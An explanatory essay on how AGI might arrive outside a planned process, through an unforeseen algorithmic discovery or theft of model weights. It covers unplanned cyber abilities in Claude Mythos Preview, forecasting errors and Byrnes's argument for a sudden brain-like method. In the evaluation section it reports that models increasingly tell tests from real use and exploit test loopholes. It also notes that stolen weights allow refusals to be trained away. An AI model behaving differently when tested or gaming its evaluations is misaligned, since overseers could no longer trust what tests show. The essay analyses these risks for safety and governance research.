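# The risk that AGI arrives through an unplanned breakthrough or theft

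## What the worry is, and what a planned route to AGI would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. This definition falls between those that require the full range of human mental abilities and those that require only the ability to do work someone would pay for. Most plans for AGI assume that a large company will build it on purpose, test it, and decide how to release it under some public scrutiny. The worry is that AGI will first reach the world through a discovery whose makers did not realize what they had found, or through the theft of a model that somebody else built.

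In one hypothetical case, a team of six rents computers to test a cheaper way of training models, expecting a gain of a few percent. Instead, the finished model plans and carries out weeks of research without help, which nobody had asked it to do or thought to test for. The team has no security staff and no plan for such a result, and a month ago it described half of the method in a public post.

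In the theft scenario, an intruder copies the file containing a powerful model that a large company has nearly finished testing. The company still has its own copy, but the intruder can now run the model without the company's filters, rules or staff.

The word "hacking" describes both scenes. Programmers often use it to mean building by trial and error, keeping whatever works without knowing why. In the news it means breaking into a computer. The worry covers both senses, and the same person could do both by stealing a model and then tinkering with it.

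### How developers make a model

Developers train modern AI models on examples instead of writing out their abilities as instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the usual method, deep learning. A model is a network of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength. In pre-training, developers show the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths to improve the next attempt. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. They then build a product around it, with a chat window, web access and other tools.

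Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, which is why the weights are worth stealing. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the file gets most of what that money paid for.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training uses a very large amount once, while running the model uses some for every answer, and more if the model works through intermediate steps first. Someone who steals a trained model therefore doesn't need the compute to train it, but still needs chips to run it.

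An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, through better algorithms or data. The best-known example is the Transformer, a network design that replaced an older one, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the switch made a huge difference, and the gap between the two designs widens as models grow. An insight of this kind can be written in a few pages or explained in a conversation, so protecting it requires different measures from protecting a file.

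Safeguards are measures that keep a model from harmful use or conduct. Developers can shape the weights themselves by removing dangerous material from the training data and by teaching the model in post-training to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards operate outside the weights, including separate software that filters harmful questions or answers, and the monitoring and account bans that the company carries out on its own servers. An intruder who copies the weights gets the trained refusals, which can be weakened with further training, but not the filters or monitoring. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, carry similar risks. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards on these models are easier to remove, that people can run the models where nobody is watching, and that no one can recall them.

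### Understanding what one builds

A deliberate route to AGI would start with understanding how the system works. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) is the classic statement of what happens without that understanding. Natural selection produced human intelligence by keeping chance mutations that helped. Yudkowsky fears that AI will come about through a similar "accretion of working algorithms", built by researchers who have no deep understanding of how the combined system works but believe that it will be friendly. In this account, the false belief causes the harm, because researchers who know that they do not understand their system can still hold back.

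He uses engineering as his standard of comparison. Chips multiply correctly billions of times a day because engineers restrict themselves to designs they understand, even though it has been proved that no general method can predict what an arbitrary computer program will do. Likewise, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will carry 30 tons with a safety margin, and doesn't need to judge every possible steel structure.

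The chapter also retells the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, to argue that a system can cross a threshold suddenly while its builders add material at a steady pace. The story also illustrates a planned route. Enrico Fermi calculated in advance that the pile of graphite and uranium would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. The crew finished layer 57 with the control rods in and padlocked them in place overnight. The next day they drew out the last rod in short steps, checking the radiation against Fermi's predictions each time. No AI developer can yet calculate in advance where a comparable threshold lies.

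Yudkowsky adds that the more computing power researchers have, the less they need to understand to build an AI, and that the extra power does not make the result safer. In his view, it is acceptable to fail at both AI and safety or to succeed at both, but cheap computing makes it easier to succeed at AI alone.

The chapter compares the early faith in neural networks to alchemy. That was a poor hint about which methods would work, since neural networks went on to produce nearly every leading system. But it holds up as a description of how people would use them, because Bengio and colleagues still count the inner workings of models as poorly understood. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, made the same forecast in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some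 massive kluge" of existing techniques, with a very different architecture from one that people would design for safety from the ground up. The largest laboratories therefore hack in the tinkerer's sense just as amateurs do, though with more people checking the results.

### Testing before use

Observing what something does can be grounds for trusting it, even when no one understands how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone could explain it, because they had seen its effects. Perhaps trials could justify trust in AI in the same way.

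Yudkowsky answers with a story that he warns may be apocryphal. The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them, and tested it on the rest, where it made no mistakes. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Even if the story is untrue, it shows how a system can pass a test and then fail elsewhere, because the test relied on the same hidden assumption as the training.

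The present evidence is better sourced but in one respect worse. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Unlike aspirin in a clinical trial, a model may therefore behave differently when it is tested. Testing is still very valuable because it can find dangerous abilities, but it cannot prove that there are none, and it cannot yet fully make up for the missing theory.

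### What it should aim at, and who decides

Even if a system does exactly what its makers intended, they may have intended the wrong thing. Yudkowsky separates technical failure, where the code does not work the way its programmers think, from philosophical failure, where they build what they meant to build but it helps no one. A planned route to AGI therefore needs defensible aims as well as defensible engineering.

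The most demanding version comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term prospects within a century at one in ten, and argues that safety has to come first. *What is existential security?* quotes his view that humanity should reach a state where such risk "is low and stays low", then enter a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future is best, and only then set about achieving it. Ord guesses that the reflection might deserve centuries. Some progress could continue in the meantime, as long as people were confident enough about the broad direction before each irreversible step. For AGI, that would rule out giving a system irreversible control over anything large while people still disagreed about the system's purpose.

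One objection is that no real project could meet this standard. *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, a post on a forum for safety researchers, argues that even a careful project would improvise its ethics, put a few people within reach of enormous power, and expose the world to a danger it had not agreed to. If the project waited for agreement, someone else would build the system first.

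Another objection is that people will die because of the delay. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposes a much longer delay, with no superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says he thinks that both a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are possible.

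These writers disagree by years about how quickly to proceed, but a stolen model would disrupt all of their plans. Even Bostrom's brief pause would work only if whoever has the system is willing to stop and nobody else is running a copy.

### Release, and what companies do now

The last part of a deliberate route is release in stages. The developer keeps the weights, lets chosen users query the model under conditions, watches what they do, and widens access as evidence comes in. Because every safeguard sometimes fails, Bengio and colleagues favour several layers. The developer can reverse these steps only if it keeps control of the weights. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats securing the weights as a task for states, and RAND, an American research organisation, has drawn up a scale of protection from SL1 to SL5.

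Today's leading companies follow this route only in part. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of stronger models. Several also tested new models and could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. The companies added safeguards in response, but released the models without resolving that question. Bengio and colleagues report that most of these commitments were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of them into law. Outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

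The companies have made the least progress on aims and on who decides. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out in detail the values that the company wants its model Claude to have, but the company wrote it itself, under conditions that it calls "nonideal". Anthropic says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition, lack of time and immature science shape its own work. A company has little to gain from admitting this, which makes the admission more believable. The admission also means that the planned route is partly an ideal, and that an AGI from outside it would differ from a company's product only in degree, with less testing, fewer safeguards and no one to hold responsible.

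### Four conditions for the feared outcome

An unplanned AGI could do great harm only if four conditions hold at once. These conditions take different forms after a discovery than after a theft.

| Condition | After an unforeseen discovery | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains the capability outside the process | The team has it when training ends, perhaps without noticing | A finished model has to exist, and its protection has to fail |
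| Safeguards are missing | Nobody has built any yet | Filters and monitoring stay behind; the intruder still has to weaken the trained refusals |
| The holder can run it at useful scale | The team could afford to train it, so it can run at least some copies | The intruder may own no suitable chips, or may have a government's data centres |
| Others are unprepared | Nobody else knows that such a system exists | The developer has the same model and can prepare, if it notices the theft |

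Because all four must hold, their probabilities multiply. Write O for obtaining the capability, S for missing safeguards, R for running it at scale and U for unprepared others:

P(harm) = P(O) × P(S given O) × P(R given O and S) × P(U given O, S and R)

The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose the chance of a successful theft in a given year is 10 percent. If a theft succeeds, the chance that the thief ends up with a model without working safeguards is 80 percent, the chance that such a thief can run it at scale is 50 percent, and the chance that everyone else is then unprepared is 50 percent. The chance of all four in a given year is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2 percent. Halving any one factor halves the result, so better security and better-prepared hospitals or power companies can reduce the risk equally. At 2 percent a year, the chance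 of at least one such event over ten independent years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

The word "given" in the formula matters because a thief able to defeat strong protection is more likely than an average criminal to work for a state, and so to have the chips. Multiplying the figures for an average criminal would understate the danger. Several conditions could also be met together. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI able to improve itself might jump sharply in ability, a holder with modest hardware might soon have a far stronger system, and others would have little time left to prepare.

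## Abilities that appear in AI models without being planned

The team of six in the earlier example did not expect its model to do weeks of research alone. A large company with a testing department can be surprised in the same way, because developers can predict a model's overall improvement fairly well but its specific abilities much less well.

### What training aims at

During pre-training on text, a model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the actual next word a probability of p, its error on that word is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of this error over a very large body of text. Because loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows, a developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to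 train it.

Developers cannot tell from that estimate which abilities a model will gain. The same small drop in loss could come from slightly better grammar everywhere or from a new grasp of some rare kind of argument. Post-training is more selective, since developers reward particular successes, such as programs that pass their tests, but skills carry over from one task to another. A model that can work out why a program crashes already has much of the knowledge needed to crash one on purpose.

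### Claude Mythos Preview

This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not train it specifically for cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing*. The company attributed the model's skill at finding software flaws to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme that gave selected partners early access, calls the skill "a direct result" of broader capability, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find weaknesses in it.

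The model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. People could no longer check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them.

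To attack a system, an attacker must find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to make the system do something its owner forbids. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on both skills and finds a clearer jump in developing exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), most of which measure exploit-writing, into one cyber index. On this index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about three months ahead. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues call Mythos Preview's exploit-writing a "step-change" and say that its ability to build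 complete chains of attack worried them most.

The skill was unplanned in the sense that Anthropic had not chosen it as a training target, but the company could foresee it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of models since 2023. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, and performance was already rising quickly when AISI judged Mythos a step up. Anyone who followed those tests would have expected a stronger model to be better at attacking computers, but had no good way to predict how much better.

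### Could smaller models do the same?

Sceptics argued that much of this ability already existed in other models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models, many of them open-weight. All eight models in one test spotted a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open model reconstructed the whole problem, but another classified the code as robust. Fort's company, AISLE, runs a competing system and has a commercial reason to argue that the system around a model matters more than the model.

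Fort also gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code. They had caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but they recognised the repaired code as safe in only 6 of 18. So many false alarms make a tool hard to use at scale. If one function in a thousand contained a flaw and the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the rest, a reviewer would face about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, because it doesn't resemble a known flaw so closely, but the problem would remain.

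*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another security company, reports a test closer to what Mythos Preview had done. Semgrep gave five models whole files instead of single functions, with eight attempts each at two of the flaws. None produced a completely correct finding. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts on the full file. Shown only the relevant function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time. The smaller models' success in Fort's test therefore depended heavily on a person having already narrowed the search.

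It is unclear from real-world data how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws than older models. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

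The tests suggest that the ability to recognise a flaw was already widespread, while the ability to search a large program with few false alarms and then build a working exploit was rarer. Few people knew, until Fort ran the test, that anyone could already download models that recognised these flaws. If the rarer ability follows from general coding skill, other developers' models should acquire it when they reach the same general level, whether or not the developers want it. Open-weight models were already catching up. In tests after the Mythos announcement, AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable in cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that this does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

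### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities often seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, and the scorer gives credit only when all 50 are right. The chance of success is then p⁵⁰. When p is 0.90, the model succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds about 8 percent of the time, and at 0.99 about 60 percent. The score rises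 steeply even though the model's accuracy on each step improves gradually. If researchers give partial credit instead, many of the sudden jumps become gradual improvements.

This is a good explanation of how a jump can arise, and it gives developers a useful task, measuring the steps. The jump can still be harmful. An attack that fails at its last step usually gets the attacker nothing, so in security the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. In one AISI simulation of a network attack, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. AISI did not publish the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed, so outsiders cannot check whether the underlying skill had been improving steadily.

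Newer evidence suggests that changes in training method can also cause jumps, a possibility that the 2022 debate largely missed because of its focus on model size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early part of the record on four measures of ability. It then tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. A change in training method probably caused this break, since the scoring of a single test cannot easily explain a break on three different measures.

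The fourth measure showed no break, possibly because its tests allow a model only five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models to work that way. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so reward good ones during training. The speed-up may be much smaller in other fields.

### The case for predictability

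General progress looks steadier than progress in any one ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in close to a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. It went from about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Several companies held the lead at different times, and none moved far from the line. On this evidence, a developer can expect its next model to be somewhat better than the last, and a government can plan for that.

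But Epoch AI found that growth in the index had already sped up once, by 90 percent around April 2024. Ordinary models had been gaining about 6 points a year. Extending that rate from o1-mini's score gives a forecast of about 147 for June 2026, which is 15 points too low. Extending a trend line works well until somebody changes the method, as an unforeseen discovery would.

The faster trend did not hold exactly either. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 2.5 points above a trend line that starts at o1-mini and rises 14 points a year, which put it roughly two months ahead of the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the trend again in November. Departures like these are far smaller than the overnight leap to AGI that people fear.

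An index is also an average, so it can hide a jump in one field. Epoch had to build a separate index for cyber tasks to measure the jump that Mythos Preview made. An average can overstate models' abilities too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

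### How wrong the forecasts were

Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow, even though progress looks regular enough to predict. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18.

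| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
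| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last error, of about 28 years, is by far the largest. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given such a result only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd had assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. A developer makes a similar mistake when they see a model pass coding tests and conclude that it is good only at coding.

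Many of these forecasts were too low for the same reason. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasters, including Todd, assumed something between the slower and faster trends. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd's forecast of AI revenue may turn out too high.

The typical forecaster predicted AI results for 2025 quite well. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The one large miss was on Cybench, a set of security tasks, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Cyber ability had therefore exceeded expectations before Mythos Preview exceeded them again. All of these forecasts covered abilities that someone had thought to measure, so the results are very weak evidence about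 abilities for which no test existed.

### The delay before outsiders know

Outsiders learn about an ability later than its developer does, sometimes much later. A company trains a model, uses it internally, then perhaps announces it, and only then can independent testers publish results. Testers may also have the wrong version of the model. Epoch AI explains that some people concluded Mythos Preview was no better at cyber tasks than GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an earlier version. Epoch AI published its own review of the evidence on 11 June, two months after Anthropic's announcement.

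Some AI models are never released. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had made available. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks, and producing training data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains but does not intend to release. The improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, but still "noticeable" on many internal tasks. The public knew about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to mention it in a risk report.

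A model that only its developer uses can still affect the outside world, because it can speed up work on its successors and an intruder can copy it. Hospitals and software companies cannot prepare for abilities they have never heard of. One reason for secrecy is that announcing a powerful model also tells thieves what to look for, but a confidential warning to a government or to the people who maintain vulnerable software would avoid most of that risk.

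Anthropic has admitted that its audits before release failed to reveal serious misbehaviour later found in its models. It said it was less confident in its risk assessment for Model 2 than in those in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer measured gains in ability. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, a better model can score only slightly higher. Until someone writes harder tests, the company learns what the new model can do mainly by using it, and may miss abilities that its staff have no reason to try.

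## Whether one new idea could let a small group build AGI

Trend lines for AI progress hold only while developers keep improving the same kind of system. Today that is the text-predicting large language model (LLM). Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a different kind of system to overtake it and thinks a small group could build one cheaply. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree, because they see LLMs on a smooth path to superintelligence.

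### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues from the human brain that at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes thinks that together they run more or less one general learning method, starting with no knowledge at birth. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex does it, but a complete and correct theory would let programmers write software with the same abilities. Byrnes calls the undiscovered method a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

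This is the best-supported step, since brains exist and learn. But that doesn't show that the method is easy to find or could run on chips with little compute. Some readers doubt that the method is missing at all. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, who thinks existing models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

Byrnes also assumes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He states this as a belief and declines to argue for it in the essay.

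Byrnes's figure for compute is also a guess. He thinks one gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level ability from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at that rate ten would need 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or 23 days, which is close to the couple of weeks he predicts. But his compute figure comes from his opinions about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay.

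How much warning anyone would get depends mostly on how much research separates the first impressive result from superintelligence. Byrnes thinks it might take 0 to 30 person-years, while *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on LLMs, puts it at millions. He introduces his figure with "I dunno", but gives reasons for a small one. LLMs become useful early because they copy what people have written, and he thinks that human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. The method that brought it to human understanding would then take it further with little extra work. Its makers could also enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. Byrnes challenges his critics to name the bottleneck that would hold such a system near human level for years, and says he cannot see one. These are reasons to expect a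 short gap, but they don't establish that it would be 30 person-years rather than 3,000.

If these guesses are right, the new method could go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, or even in a single training run, before its makers had released anything. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could use it, and governments that watched only giant data centres would miss most of them. Byrnes estimated that the method would "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years.

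### What he has said since

In early 2026 Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he still expected the new method to go from "almost nobody's heard of it" to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less. But he had stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau", because the word implies that they stop improving at everything. Chess programs, for example, keep getting better at chess without becoming able to do science. He also admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have said LLMs would be less powerful than they turned out to be.

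His objection to LLMs is now narrower. He thinks that they can combine existing knowledge, perhaps even into a new mathematical concept, but cannot then spend months building further concepts on top of it, because most of what they know is in weights that stay fixed after training. If someone sealed millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years without new training data, he doubts that they would invent science, as people did. A title from later in the year, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, shows that he had not given up the underlying claim. (RL is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.)

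The narrower objection is harder to refute, but it also makes the new method less necessary. Byrnes told Shapira he had no strong opinion on whether an AI would need that kind of open-ended learning to take over the world, though he leaned towards thinking LLMs could not do it. An LLM might therefore count as AGI and still fail his sealed-box test.

### Why nobody has found it yet

A common reply, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that valuable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long. On this view, if a far better way to build AI existed, the companies spending billions on AI would have found it, or would at least be using a worse version of it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be extremely profitable, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier.

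He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2025 nobody had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize, but Byrnes argued that the proof might still be elegant. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras in December 2026, describes another result. That month Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the decades-old question of whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of that space, other than zero alone, into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. A formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

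The five-page paper supports Byrnes on one point, that a long, well-staffed search can miss a simple answer. Experts had looked for decades without finding the short answer the paper gives. The Riemann proof supports him less, because a solvable problem may not have a simple solution.

The invariant subspace paper counts against Byrnes's view of who makes discoveries. He had compared LLMs to programming libraries and search engines, which help researchers without replacing them, but here the model found the argument and people checked it. He had also told Shapira that LLMs do well at Olympiad mathematics because they have seen tens of thousands of similar problems with solutions. That doesn't explain well how a model found an answer that nobody had. If an unreleased model can find a short proof that experts missed, one may also find a short learning method that they missed, and it would do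 so inside a large company.

The analogy is loose for either side of the argument. Mathematicians had stated these questions exactly, but nobody can state "how does intelligence work?" so precisely. A computer can check a proof, while researchers can check a new learning method only by training something with it. Byrnes now denies that LLMs can build a new field over months, and a proof of one theorem doesn't test that claim.

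### Small steps or one jump

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the fullest reply in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He argued that somebody will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. That version might need a thousand times more compute than a brain, so people with large clusters of chips would be the first to get much use from it. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a large cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

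He also doubts that a simple idea takes little work to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet developers needed many years to get from that core to today's models. Developers could also combine an early version of the new method with copying from human text, which would make it useful sooner and at a lower level of capability. Byrnes thinks copying would get in the way, just as a student would learn less by repeating whatever a teacher said in the same situation than by asking what it meant.

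Even AlphaZero only partly supports Byrnes's argument. Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ, and puts a skilled Go player 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman system 7.5 above it. He estimates that AlphaZero needed roughly 30 to 300 times more compute to get from the first level to the second. For AI matching top humans in general, he expects slower returns, at about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times more compute. Starting from Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, that is nearly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 40 times what GPT-4 took. In that case, a small group could reach human level on its own but would need a large company's chips to go far beyond it, unless it found further improvements to the method.

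Another commenter appealed to evolution, which keeps a change only if it helps straight away. If the brain's method has, say, 20 parts, each must have been useful when it appeared, so AI researchers should also see gains as they find each one. Someone else answered that engineers who copy a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing until they add the last piece, even though the original inventors improved it gradually. Byrnes replied that he starts counting only when the new method does something impressive that LLMs cannot do, and by then nearly all the parts would be in place.

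That answer has become stronger as LLMs have improved. A program that learned as well as a rat would have impressed people in 1990, but few investors would notice it now. A rival method can therefore get much further before it attracts attention, so its arrival would seem more sudden. But better LLMs also weaken Byrnes's case, because they could help people study the breakthrough he describes or defend against it.

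The history of LLMs gives some evidence about how large a step one new idea can be. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested key innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* explains that most of the total came from a few innovations whose advantage grows with compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes takes this history as weak evidence for his view that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given method can do. If a new idea resembles the Transformer, much of its advantage will show up only in models that a small group cannot afford to train.

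### How often technologies jump

Past inventions offer a way to judge Byrnes's scenario without settling how the brain works. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. The researchers projected each trend forward at its past rate and measured how many years early each new record came. If a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, a value of 800 five years later would represent 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

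They found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. Twelve trends (32 percent) had a jump of at least a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier record. Ten events caused all of these jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the events and suggests why they happened. Five of these events show how varied the reasons are.

| Event | What jumped | Size, in years of earlier progress | Possible reason |
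|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians, and earlier armies had little use for such a gun |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft were already fast but had lacked the range |
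| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | An unexpected class of materials |

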